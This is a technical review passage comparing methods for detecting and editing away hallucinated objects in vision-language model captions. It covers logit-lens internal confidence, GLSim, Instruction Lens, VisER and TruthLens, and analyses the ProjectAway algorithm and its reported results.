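When an object's name takes up several vocabulary tokens, a detector can use the first token, the last token or an average. Two groups compared these options. The choice made little difference to Park and Li's detector, GLSim, which had AUROC values of 83.7%, 83.3% and 83.4%, respectively, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It mattered more for VisER, the detector of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, which had values of 86.2%, 79.6% and 85.1%.

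Neither test included the rule that Nick Jiang and colleagues use for internal confidence. The results also include single-token names, which could hide large changes for multi-token names like "hot dog".

### Look-alikes and false support

A hallucinated object can resemble something that is in the picture. Park and Li describe a photograph of a motorcycle in which the model mentioned a handbag that was not there. A score that compares the word "handbag" with the best-matching image tokens was too high, probably because of the motorcycle's leather seat. Lai and colleagues note that spoons and knives share a silver material. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated a spoon on a breakfast table, and GLSim classified it as real.

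These two examples concern similarity scores, but the same kind of error occurs with internal confidence. Park and Li show hallucinated objects that have high internal confidence in the wrong part of the picture. Another example is the hallucinated "bag" in Lai and colleagues' skiing scene.

Competition between words gives some protection against look-alikes, but a knife covers several tokens, and some are less clear than others. Suppose the token for the blade gives 95% to "knife" and 1% to "spoon", while the token for the handle gives 40% to "knife", 30% to "fork" and 25% to "spoon". Each word's score is its maximum across the tokens, so "knife" scores 95% from the blade and "spoon" scores 25% from the handle. A hallucinated spoon would then pass LLaVA's 10% threshold because of one ambiguous part of a real knife.

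Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give examples in which the whole scene makes an absent object plausible. A bathroom suggests a toothbrush, elevated rails suggest a train, and a skateboarder's poles and posture suggest skis. The researchers do not report the internal confidence for these objects, and it may not have been high in every case.

For the skis, one part of VisER was high and another was low. The high part measures how closely the word resembles the image tokens that support it best. It weights each token by its probability for "ski" divided by the total over all tokens, so the weights add up to one even if every probability is tiny. The low part uses the total itself. Internal confidence also depends on the actual size of the probabilities, so it might have flagged the skis correctly.

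On average, hallucinated objects have some support in the image tokens. For each object, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues added up the probabilities of its word over all image tokens at the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, then converted the total to a value between 0.5 (no support) and 1. The average was 0.686 for 1,510 real objects and 0.559 for 416 hallucinated ones. A hallucinated object with the average value for its group would have about 30% as much total probability as a real object with the average value for its group.

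Unlike internal confidence, this total grows with the size of the object. A small real object could therefore have a lower total than a hallucinated object with weak support in many tokens. The averages do not show how many hallucinated objects have a single token above the threshold.

False support for an object sometimes comes from only a few image tokens, and Che and colleagues could set these tokens to zero with little effect on real objects. One could therefore accept an object only when several tokens support it.

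However, a small real object also has only a few tokens. In GLSim, Park and Li average over the tokens that best match the object's word. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they got the highest AUROC with 32 tokens, or about 6% of the image. An object 17 pixels wide touches about four patches, so most of those 32 tokens would show something else. Averaging over 32 tokens may work better for most objects but make small real ones look more like hallucinations.

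## Later scores that change what is read or compared

Internal confidence compares every image token, at every layer, with one fixed vector for the object's word and keeps the highest probability. Most later scores still use the logit lens, but they compare the image tokens with a different vector, read different tokens, or add evidence from the caption.

### Comparing image tokens with the generated word

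Internal confidence can fail to flag a wrong colour for an object because something else in the picture has that colour. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly calls someone's hair green when the jacket is green.

The cause is the vector used for the comparison. The logit of a word $o$ at an image token is the dot product $w_o \cdot h_l(k_i)$, where $w_o$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. That row is the same for green hair and green jackets. Phukan and colleagues replace it with the hidden vector of the word in the model's own answer, which already contains information from the preceding text. Their score, Contextual Lens, is the highest cosine similarity between this vector and any image token:

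$$S_{\mathrm{CL}}(o) = \max_i\, \cos\big(h_{l_I}(k_i),\, h_{l_T}(o)\big), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The image tokens come from one layer, $l_I$, and the word's vector from another, $l_T$. If the answer has several tokens, as "traffic light" does, the score uses the average of their vectors, so it no longer needs a rule for combining their probabilities.

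There is also no softmax, so "couch" and "sofa" can both match the same image token without having to share a total probability of 100%. The length of the hidden vectors no longer matters, since cosine similarity divides by it. But without a softmax, a clear match for "knife" does not lower the score of "spoon".

Phukan and colleagues tested the score on short answers to 250 test questions per category. The table gives the mAP for Qwen2-VL-7B, with the mAP of a random ranking in the second column.

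| Question about | Random | Internal confidence | Output probability | Contextual Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as colour | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Spatial relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Actions | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Counts | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

Internal confidence is close to random on the first three rows. Contextual Lens does better except on counting, where the output probability performs much better. For one picture of people, the answers "3" and "2" scored 0.891 and 0.892.

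The gains were smaller on the other model tested, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B. Contextual Lens scored 0.825 on attributes, compared with 0.820 for the output probability, and the two scored the same on spatial relations.

These results are weak evidence about captions, because Phukan and colleagues left out the benchmark's questions about which objects are present. Other groups have since tried the score on caption objects, with inconsistent results. In the tests of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, its AUROC was 11 points above that of internal confidence on InternVL3 but 19 points below it on LLaVA-NeXT. The choice of layers may explain some of this inconsistency. Phukan and colleagues chose theirs using 250 labelled examples per category, and a pair of layers that suits one model or task may not suit another.

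A score that uses the word's hidden vector also depends on the caption. Chen and colleagues found that such scores vary partly with the word's position.

### Using the logit lens only to find the object

GLSim, by Park and Li, separates two jobs that internal confidence does with one number, which are finding the part of the picture that best fits a word and judging how well it fits. The logit lens does only the finding. For LLaVA-1.5, the steps are:

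1. Decode the image tokens at layer 32 and pick the 32 that give the object's word the highest probability.
2. Take the average cosine similarity between those tokens and the word's hidden vector at layer 31. This is the local score.
3. Take the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the last token of the prompt. This is the global score.
4. Add the two, with weights of 0.4 for the local score and 0.6 for the global one.

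The last prompt token comes after the whole image, so its vector can summarise the scene. When Park and Li instead used the average of all image tokens as the summary, the global score's AUROC fell from 79.3% to 71.3%.

The global and local scores can correct each other. In a birthday scene without a table, the global score for "dining table" was high, presumably because tables are common at parties, but the local score was low. In the motorcycle scene, where the leather seat seemed to be evidence of a handbag, the local score for "handbag" was high but the global score was low, since a handbag does not fit the rest of the scene.

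Park and Li's results on COCO show how much each change contributes:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 72.9% | 69.1% |
| Similarity to the single best image token | 76.5% | 73.1% |
| Similarity to the best tokens, averaged | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Global score alone | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| Global and local scores together | 83.7% | 83.0% |

The score in the second row uses a similarity instead of the probability, but it also uses a single late layer instead of a search over all layers. Some of its gain over the first row could therefore come from reading fewer layers.

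Park and Li also compared ways of choosing the 32 tokens. On LLaVA, the local score reached 78.8% with the logit lens, 76.2% with cosine similarity, and 66.3% with attention. The logit lens thus seems better at locating an object than at giving probabilities that can be compared across objects.

GLSim's advantage over internal confidence is much smaller or absent outside the models it was developed on. Lai and colleagues found that GLSim's AUROC was 10 points higher than internal confidence's on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 1 point higher on InstructBLIP and 4 points lower on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. The advantage also depends on how the model generates its caption. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues switched LLaVA-1.5 from greedy decoding to beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and returns the most probable one, GLSim fell from 84.1% to 76.5%, while internal confidence rose by a point.

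### Reading the instruction tokens

Lai and colleagues decode the hidden vectors of the instruction's words rather than those of the image tokens. In LLaVA, the instruction comes after the image, so these vectors can take in information from every image token. Some of them decode to what the picture shows, such as "Baseball" and "MLB" for a photograph of a baseball game.

Their calibration term is built like internal confidence, but takes the maximum over the instruction tokens $z_j$ at a single layer, the second to last:

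$$S_{\mathrm{cal}}(o) = \max_j\, \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, z_j / \tau\big)_o, \qquad \tau = 10$$

Dividing the logits by 10 makes the term vary much less. A word whose logit is 10 higher than another's in the same distribution would normally be about 22,000 times as probable, but after the division it is only 2.7 times as probable.

Multiplying internal confidence by this term gives the calibrated score $c_o \cdot S_{\mathrm{cal}}(o)$. Suppose a hallucinated bag has an internal confidence of 70% and a real pair of skis has 60%. If the calibration term is twice as high for the skis, they correctly get the higher calibrated score.

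On COCO, multiplying internal confidence by the new term raised the AUROC from 73.45% to 83.93% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 67.68% to 78.84% on Qwen3-VL. Most of the gain comes from the new term, which reaches 80.41% and 77.06% by itself. The image tokens add about 3.5 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 2 on Qwen3-VL.

Lai and colleagues argue that instruction tokens filter out misleading information from the image tokens. They show that the scores of real and hallucinated objects overlap less at the instruction tokens, but they do not test whether filtering is the cause. The smaller overlap has at least three plausible explanations.

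Attention gives an instruction token a weighted average of information from the image, which dilutes readings that come from only a few image tokens. If the weights were equal, three stray tokens that decode to "bag" would contribute 0.5% of that average, and a hundred tokens showing a skier would contribute 17%. Real attention is far from equal, but a wrong reading in a few places should still influence an average less than a maximum. A small real object would also be diluted, and Lai and colleagues do not report accuracy by object size.

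The second explanation is that a few instruction tokens at one layer offer far fewer chances of a false match than 18,432 image-token vectors. This can't be the full explanation, because more instruction tokens helped. The full detector's AUROC on LLaVA rose from 86.93% to 89.33% with a longer instruction of the same meaning, and fell to 85.63% with a shorter one.

Timing may also matter. The instruction comes just before the caption, so its vectors may represent what the model is about to describe. They might not represent a fork that the model adds later because it has just written "plate". The classifiers of Kogilathota and colleagues, which predicted hallucinations before the caption began, also worked best on the user's query tokens for most models.

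All three explanations hold only if the instruction comes after the image. If the instruction comes first, its tokens cannot use information from the image, and the calibration term would measure only which words the instruction makes likely.

Like the original, calibrated internal confidence does not depend on where the caption mentions a word, because the instruction tokens also come before the caption. This is not true of the full detector, Instruction Lens, which also uses the hidden vector of the caption's word, $h_o$. It adds two parts:

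$$S_{\mathrm{Ins}}(o) = 0.4\; S_{\mathrm{cal}}(o)\, S_{\mathrm{local}}(o) + 0.6\; \bar p(o)\left(2 - \frac{\lVert h_o - \bar z\rVert}{\lVert h_o\rVert}\right)$$

$S_{\mathrm{local}}$ is GLSim's local score. The other part of the score uses the four instruction tokens that give the object's word the highest probability. Their average vector is $\bar z$ and their average probability is $\bar p(o)$. An object scores highly if these tokens decode to its word and their average vector is close to $h_o$.

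Instruction Lens has an AUROC of 86.93% on LLaVA-1.5, only 3 points more than calibrated internal confidence. Its AUROC on Qwen3-VL is 81.02%. It took 104.5 milliseconds per image on LLaVA, about 6% of the time needed to generate the caption.

### Reading only the attended region

Internal confidence counts a bench as present if any image token decodes to "bench", even if that token did not influence the model's choice of the word. The Logit-Lens Consistency Check, introduced in *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), searches only the image tokens that receive the most attention from the word.

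They first observed that in layers 20 to 27, LLaVA-1.5-7B attends heavily to the image when generating words for objects, and about as much for hallucinated objects as for real ones. Real and hallucinated objects differ in what the attended image tokens decode to. For a real suitcase, the tokens decoded to "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". For a hallucinated cell phone, the model attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to anything like a phone.

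The check works as follows:

1. Treat a generated word as an object if its attention to the image, averaged over layers 20 to 27, is above 0.15.
2. Find the three image tokens with the most attention from the word in those layers.
3. Decode each of them and keep only its most probable word.
4. Call the object real if the decoded words are close enough in meaning to the generated one, and hallucinated otherwise.

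The last step uses a similarity measure, such as one based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, with a threshold of 0.8. "Vehicle" can therefore support "car", which solves part of the synonym problem. It is unclear from the published rule whether one match among the three tokens is enough.

On 500 COCO images, the check had a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%, compared with 67% and 69% for internal confidence. Wang and colleagues do not report the share of hallucinated objects, but under the bell-curve model from earlier, the figures for internal confidence fit a test with equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects. If so, precision would be lower in ordinary captions. With 22% of objects hallucinated, about 51% of the check's warnings would be correct, compared with 37% for internal confidence.

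However, attention is a questionable guide to where an object is. It was the worst of the three methods Park and Li tried for choosing image tokens, and they found that it often picks irrelevant regions. The two results may be compatible. If attention picks irrelevant regions more often for hallucinated objects than for real ones, a failed match is informative even when the region is wrong. But a real object would also fail the check if its word attended to the wrong region.

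The check would not help with the papaya whose tokens decode to "apple". If the generated word "apple" attends to those tokens, it matches their decoded label, even though both are wrong.

SVAR, which Zhangqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses attention without decoding anything. It adds up the attention from the object's word to all image tokens and averages the sum over the heads of layers 5 to 18:

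$$S_{\mathrm{SVAR}}(o) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|\,H}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i} A_{l,h}(o, i)$$

Here $A_{l,h}(o,i)$ is the attention from the word to image token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. Attention to the blurry patch of ground counts as much as attention to a real phone would. In Lai and colleagues' tests, SVAR still scores slightly higher than internal confidence on LLaVA-1.5 and 8 points higher on Qwen3-VL, and it takes only 13 to 16 milliseconds.

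When a score adds up evidence over the whole image, a hallucinated word can appear strongly supported because it matches many regions weakly, as *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) describes. A real object should match some specific region strongly, which favours scores based on a strong local match, such as internal confidence.

### Weighing the image against the caption

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' detector, VisER, combines evidence from the image tokens with an estimate of how far the word could have come from the caption instead. The first part, visual evidence, starts from the same comparison as GLSim's global score, between the word and the last token of the prompt. It then multiplies the similarity by a gate that depends on the total logit-lens probability of the word:

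$$\mathrm{VE}(o) = \cos(h_{\mathrm{last}}, h_o)\cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i p_i(o)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is the average total over 100 unlabelled images. The gate lies between 0.5 and 1, so an object with no trace in the image tokens loses half its score.

The second part, visual reliance, is a ratio:

$$\mathrm{VR}(o) = \frac{S_{\mathrm{img}}(o)}{S_{\mathrm{img}}(o) + S_{\mathrm{text}}(o)}$$

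$S_{\mathrm{img}}$ measures how similar the word's hidden vector is to the image tokens that decode most strongly to it. $S_{\mathrm{text}}$ measures how similar the word is to the ten closest earlier words in the caption, using their input vectors, which do not depend on context. If $S_{\mathrm{img}}$ is 0.6 and $S_{\mathrm{text}}$ is 0.4, the ratio is 0.60. If "knife" and "fork" appear earlier in the caption and raise $S_{\mathrm{text}}$ for "spoon" to 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.43. On LLaVA-1.5, VisER weights visual evidence at 0.4 and visual reliance at 0.6.

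On that model, similarity to the last prompt token had an AUROC of 72.3% alone, 83.9% with the gate, and 86.2% with visual reliance added. The gate, which is a logit-lens score, therefore accounts for most of the gain.

Visual reliance may also bring back some of the position effect. A longer caption gives more words to choose from, so the average similarity of the ten closest words can only stay the same or rise, whatever the picture shows. This is consistent with Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' blank-image test, where visual reliance still separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 70.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and VisER as a whole reached 71.4%. A score that depended only on the picture would have fallen to 50%. Internal confidence fell to about that level in Chen and colleagues' grey-image test.

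The table compares the untrained scores on COCO by AUROC, in percent. The first two columns are from Lai and colleagues, who used samples of 5,000 images, and the last two are from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, who used 500.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 73.5 | 67.7 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Contextual Lens | 70.8 | 63.4 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
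| SVAR | 74.0 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| GLSim | 83.2 | 73.3 | 84.1 | 69.7 |
| Instruction Lens | 86.9 | 81.0 | – | – |
| VisER | – | – | 86.2 | 80.1 |

Each group finds its own detector best, and neither tested the other's. Both also studied their settings on COCO images, which may favour their own scores somewhat. The gains over internal confidence on COCO are still 10 points or more on most models. They are smaller on InstructBLIP-7B, where Instruction Lens leads by 4 points and VisER by 1, and on LLaVA-NeXT, where VisER leads by 3.

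Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also compared VisER with asking LLaVA-1.5-7B whether each object was in the image. On equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects, VisER was right 78.7% of the time. The model's answers were right 67.8% of the time, and it said yes too often.

### Another way to decode the image tokens

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment from July 2026 on this tendency to answer yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 photographs without one, and it answered yes every time. The author then looked for "lamp" in the image tokens using the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic.

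The logit lens treats a middle-layer vector as if it had already reached the last layer. The Jacobian lens estimates what the remaining layers would do to it. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it describes how a small change at layer $l$ affects the model's later output. Averaging it over many inputs gives a matrix $\bar J_l$, which the lens applies before the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\, h_l(k_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } W_U\, \bar J_l\, h_l(k_i)$$

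Among 32,000 vocabulary tokens, the words for objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. The median rank was 111 for "lamp" when the question mentioned a lamp that was not in the picture, and 430 for absent objects that the question did not mention. The image tokens therefore distinguished the lamp from objects in the picture, although the model's answer did not. When the question offered a choice, such as "a lamp or a dog?", the model was right in 77 of 78 cases.

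The plain logit lens separated the objects just as well, with median ranks of about 11 for present objects and 282 and 3,142 for absent ones. The post gives no AUROC, and a good rank does not guarantee a high probability, but nothing in these results suggests that the Jacobian lens would improve internal confidence. The Jacobian lens helped only inside the CLIP vision encoder, where the logit lens performed at chance. Even there, it needed a correction for words that score highly on every image and an average over all patches, so it could not have located an object.

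The ranks of 111 and 430 are relevant to yes/no questions. In this experiment, the question came before the image, so the word "lamp" could influence the image tokens, and naming the lamp made it easier to find in them. A detector would therefore be biased towards accepting an object named in a question that precedes the image. This cannot happen when the image comes first, as in the captioning tests on LLaVA.

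### Training the score into the model

In *TruthLens*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026) use the last hidden vectors at the object words instead of the image tokens. They found that a linear classifier on these vectors could separate real from hallucinated objects, while the output probabilities separated them poorly. So they fine-tuned the model to express the difference in its output.

The method scores each object word using the probability of a special token that the model almost never writes. The score is 28 plus the logarithm of that probability. During fine-tuning, a loss pushes one tenth of the score towards 1 for real objects and 0 for hallucinated ones. The token's probability should then be about $e^{-18}$, or 15 in a billion, at a real object and about $e^{-28}$, more than 20,000 times smaller, at a hallucinated one. Both probabilities are so small that the token still practically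 never appears in a caption. A second loss keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model.

Wu and colleagues attribute the need for training to the unembedding matrix. For LLaVA-1.5, they measured how strongly the matrix responds to the direction that separates real from hallucinated objects. They got 0.024 on a scale up to 1, which they take as a sign that the matrix barely responds to that direction. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically give $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. The measured value is no lower than chance, so it does not explain why the output probabilities do badly.

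After fine-tuning on 4,000 labelled COCO images, the AUROC on COCO was 90.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 91.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 72.9% and 63.9% for internal confidence. LLaVA's results on thirteen general benchmarks hardly changed.

Some of that accuracy is specific to COCO. On Objects365, which the fine-tuning did not use, the AUROC was 77.9% for LLaVA and 71.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, still about 9 and 10 points higher than internal confidence. Training on CHAIR labels can also teach a model to repeat CHAIR's mistakes, such as treating the colour orange as a hallucinated fruit, and can teach it where hallucinations usually appear in a caption. Wu and colleagues did not test for either effect.

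### What each score needs

All these scores use vectors, attention weights or probabilities from the run that writes the caption. The detector of Che and colleagues instead changes some image tokens and generates the answer again. In Lai and colleagues' measurements on LLaVA, this took 3.9 seconds, twice as long as generating the answer. Reading fewer layers also saves memory. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured peak memory use of 15.8 gigabytes for internal confidence and 13.3 for VisER.

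Choosing a threshold for any score requires some labelled images. The table lists what else each score needs, with layer numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B where they are known.

| Score | Layers | Tuning | Labels | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | all 32 | none | none | none |
| Contextual Lens | one for the image, one for the word | both layers | examples for choosing the layers | none |
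| GLSim | 32 for the image, 31 for the word | layers, number of image tokens, weight | only to check the settings | none |
| Calibrated internal confidence | all 32 for the image, 31 for the instruction | layer and divisor | only to check the settings | none |
| Instruction Lens | 32 for the image, 31 for the instruction and the word | as for GLSim, plus the divisor, a constant and the number of instruction tokens | only to check the settings | none |
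| Logit-Lens Consistency Check | 20–27 | layer range, number of image tokens, two thresholds | only to check the settings | none |
| SVAR | 5–18 | layer range | only to check the settings | none |
| VisER | 32 for the image, 31 for the word | layers, number of caption words, weight, gate scale | only to check the settings; the gate scale uses 100 unlabelled images | none |
| Jacobian lens | any | one average matrix per layer | none | derivatives over many inputs, once per model |
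| TruthLens | final output | fine-tuning, 6 to 12 hours on four GPUs | 4,000 labelled images | none after training |

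## Projecting an object's direction out of the image tokens

If the image tokens contain a trace of a hallucinated object, one can subtract the trace and let the model write the caption again. Nick Jiang and colleagues do this with an algorithm called ProjectAway. For an object such as a bench, it works as follows:

1. Pass the word "bench" through the language model as ordinary text. Keep the hidden vector of its last token at layer $l^T$, and call it $t$.
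2. Run the model on the image and the prompt as far as layer $l^I$, and take the hidden vector $k$ of each image token.
3. Compute the dot product $k \cdot t$. If it is positive, replace $k$ with the vector $k'$ below. Otherwise, leave $k$ as it is.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited image tokens and let the model write a new caption.

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

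The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of the direction to subtract. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so it affects only the current image.

ProjectAway edits every image token whose dot product with the object's direction is positive, wherever the token is in the picture. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that LLaVA models take information about an object from a few of the tokens in its region and some in the background, which is a reason not to edit only the tokens at the object's location.

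### The geometry of the edit

In two dimensions, let $k = (3, 4)$ and $t = (2, 0)$. The dot product is 6 and $\lVert t\rVert^2$ is 4, so the part of $k$ that lies along $t$ is $1.5\,t = (3, 0)$. The edit subtracts $\alpha$ times this part:

| $\alpha$ | $k'$ | Length of $k'$ | Model that uses this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (3, 4) | 5 | – |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 4 | – |
| 1.5 | (−1.5, 4) | 4.3 | InstructBLIP |
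| 2 | (−3, 4) | 5 | LLaVA-NeXT, Cambrian-1 |
| 3.5 | (−7.5, 4) | 8.5 | LLaVA-1.5 |

The algorithm multiplies the token's component along $t$ by $1-\alpha$. The paper calls this orthogonalisation, but the token ends up at a right angle to $t$ only when $\alpha = 1$. Nick Jiang and colleagues use weights greater than 1, which reverse the component. For LLaVA-1.5, the reversed component is 2.5 times as large as the original.

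With weights this high, the edit must apply only when the dot product is positive. Otherwise, it would turn a token at $(-3, 4)$ into $(7.5, 4)$, adding the object to a part of the picture that had no trace of it. The length of $t$ makes no difference, so $(200, 0)$ gives the same results as $(2, 0)$.

How much the edit distorts a token depends on the cosine similarity $c$ between $k$ and $t$:

$$\frac{\lVert k'\rVert}{\lVert k\rVert} = \sqrt{1 + (\alpha^2 - 2\alpha)\,c^2}$$

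In the example, $c$ is 0.6, so $\alpha = 3.5$ makes the token 70% longer. If $c$ were 0.1, the same $\alpha$ would make it only 3% longer. Nick Jiang and colleagues do not report values of $c$, so it is unclear which case is closer to a real edit.

Objects with similar names or uses may have similar directions. Suppose the direction for "fork" is $(1, 0)$ and the direction for "knife" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. A token of a real knife is $(4, 3)$, which lies along "knife" with a component of 5. Subtracting the "fork" direction with $\alpha = 3.5$ to remove a hallucinated fork moves the token to $(-10, 3)$, and its component along "knife" drops to −6.2. In this example the edit removes the knife along with the fork. Directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions may overlap much less than these two.

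### Removing objects with known labels

Nick Jiang and colleagues first tested the edit separately from the detector, using CHAIR's labels to decide what to remove. In 5,000 random images from COCO's training set, they edited out the COCO objects that each caption mentioned. They removed these objects either one at a time or all together within each group, hallucinated or real. The removal rate is the share of targeted objects that the new caption no longer mentions.

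| Objects targeted | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Hallucinated, all together | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Real, one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Real, all together | 15.0% | 8.3% |

A hallucinated object was therefore 12 times as likely to disappear as a real one in LLaVA, and 5 times as likely in InstructBLIP. This difference is useful because a detector that wrongly flags a real object will often do no harm.

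Removing several hallucinated objects together succeeds less often than removing them one at a time, by 9 points for InstructBLIP and 13 points for LLaVA. Both tests target the same kind of object in the same captions, so the drop suggests some interference between the edits, although the paper concludes that there is none.

### Why real objects are harder to remove

Nick Jiang and colleagues think that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they leave weaker traces in the image tokens. The objects' lower internal confidence is consistent with this explanation, but the arithmetic of the edit does not support it.

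ProjectAway subtracts an amount proportional to the component along $t$, so a large component does not survive better than a small one. With $\alpha = 3.5$, a component of 1 becomes −2.5 and a component of 10 becomes −25. If a model recognised a horse only by the component along "horse", a real horse would be at least as easy to remove as a hallucinated one. Real objects must also reach the caption in some other way.

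The image tokens may represent a real object in several directions, and the direction for its name is only one of them. When Neo and colleagues overwrote whole tokens at and around an object's location, about 72% of the objects disappeared from LLaVA's descriptions. ProjectAway can edit all 576 tokens, but only along one direction, and it removes 6.9% of real objects. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because Neo and colleagues used small objects and kept only images in which LLaVA no longer named the object once noise covered it. That excluded objects the model could name from the rest of the scene.

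This likely applies to people. The tokens that show a person often seem to decode to more specific words. If the edit subtracts "person" but leaves "player", the caption may still mention a player, and CHAIR will count the person as not removed.

Image information can also reach the prompt's tokens before the edit. In LLaVA the edit happens at layer 19, after the prompt's tokens have attended to the unedited image tokens in earlier layers. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) tested how much image information the prompt's tokens hold by preventing the caption's words from attending to the image at all. The large model InternVL2-76B still wrote captions that named the main objects.

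Kaduri and colleagues compared these captions with the originals using the F1 score, which combines the share of the original caption's objects that appear in the new one with the share of the new caption's objects that appear in the original. The average over 80 COCO images was 0.4. Even captions that blocking left almost unchanged scored only about 0.8, because the language model comparing them was sometimes inconsistent about which objects counted as the same. When they instead prevented the prompt's tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to zero.

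The caption's own words also attend to unedited image tokens in the layers before 19. Che and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5, more than 55% of an object word's attention to the image goes to the object's own region from layer 10 to layer 25, with a peak at layer 15. But Wang and colleagues found that total attention to the image is fairly low from layer 3 to layer 19 and rises from layer 20. The edit therefore comes just before the layers where the caption's words attend most to the image, but after some layers where they already attend to it.

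InstructBLIP provides a test of this explanation because its edit is made at layer 1, before much information can have left the image tokens. Real objects are easier to remove in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA, but about 84% of them still survive. Information leaving the tokens before the edit may explain some of the difference between the two models, but it can't be the main reason that real objects survive.

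The rest of the scene could also lead the model to name an object after the edit has removed its direction from the image tokens. But this would preserve hallucinated objects at least as much as real ones, so it does not explain why the edit affects them differently. It also leaves unexplained why the edit works on hallucinations that came from the text. This may be because $\alpha = 3.5$ reverses the object's component, so that the image tokens point away from the object, which could outweigh the suggestion from the text. This explanation would fit the finding that higher weights remove more hallucinations, but it is untested.

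Finally, hallucinated objects may be easy to remove because almost any change to the caption removes them. They tend to appear late in captions, as Chen and colleagues confirmed, so a caption that changes early on may never mention them, whereas a real horse in the middle of the picture will appear in nearly any caption.

Che and colleagues found a similar difference without using a word's direction. When they replaced the eight image tokens that received the most attention from an object's word with zeros, about 80% of hallucinated objects disappeared, compared with about 10% of real ones. The real objects that disappeared tended to be small or at the edge of the image. When they replaced five tokens instead, using zeros removed 74% of hallucinated objects, and using a randomly chosen image token removed 63%.

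These edits targeted specific locations, so they do not show that an arbitrary change would work as well. A direct control would subtract the direction of an unrelated word, such as "giraffe" for an image of a kitchen, and count how many hallucinated forks and spoons still disappear. Nick Jiang and colleagues do not report such a control, so it is hard to tell how much of the 86% depends on subtracting the right direction.

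### New hallucinations in the edited captions

Removing all the labelled hallucinations from LLaVA's captions lowered the number of hallucinated objects from 4,372 to 3,348, counting each object once per caption. This is a reduction of only 23%, although 72.8% of the targeted objects disappeared. Both figures can be right if the new captions contain hallucinations that the old ones did not:

$$4372 \times (1 - 0.728) \approx 1189 \text{ old ones left}, \qquad 3348 - 1189 \approx 2159 \text{ new ones}$$

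About 2,200 of the hallucinated objects in the edited captions, or nearly two thirds, must then be new. This is an inference, since the paper gives no count of new hallucinations, and it assumes that the removal rate and the totals cover the same objects. For example, if the removal rate is an average over captions, the share of all hallucinated objects removed could be lower. If that share were 48%, there would still be more than 1,000 new hallucinations, and there would be none only if it were as low as 23%.

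For InstructBLIP, the same calculation gives about 1,170 old hallucinations that remain and 1,500 new ones. The total fell 41%, from 4,545 to 2,672, so InstructBLIP benefits more than LLaVA even though the removal rates are almost the same.

Only the 2,555 LLaVA captions (51.1%) that contained a hallucinated object needed an edit. If the others stayed as they were, the edited captions gained an average of 0.84 new hallucinated objects each, close to the average of 0.87 in LLaVA's original captions. The edited model seems to have written a new caption that avoided most of the old mistakes but made new ones about as often as usual. For InstructBLIP the figures are 0.56 and 0.91, so the edit may also have made new mistakes less likely in that model.

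The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 51.1% to 35.5% for LLaVA and from 54.1% to 33.2% for InstructBLIP.

The number of real objects hardly changed, rising from 15,053 to 15,061 for LLaVA and from 14,178 to 14,189 for InstructBLIP. Nick Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models replace removed hallucinations with objects they are more confident about. This may be true of some replacements, but the totals do not show how many real objects the captions gained and lost.

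The test on real objects shows roughly how large this turnover can be. Trying to edit out all the real objects in LLaVA's captions removed 8.3% of them, or about 1,250, but the total number of real objects fell by only 227. The new captions must therefore have mentioned about 1,000 real objects that the old ones had left out. The number of hallucinated objects also rose, by 211 for LLaVA and 533 for InstructBLIP.

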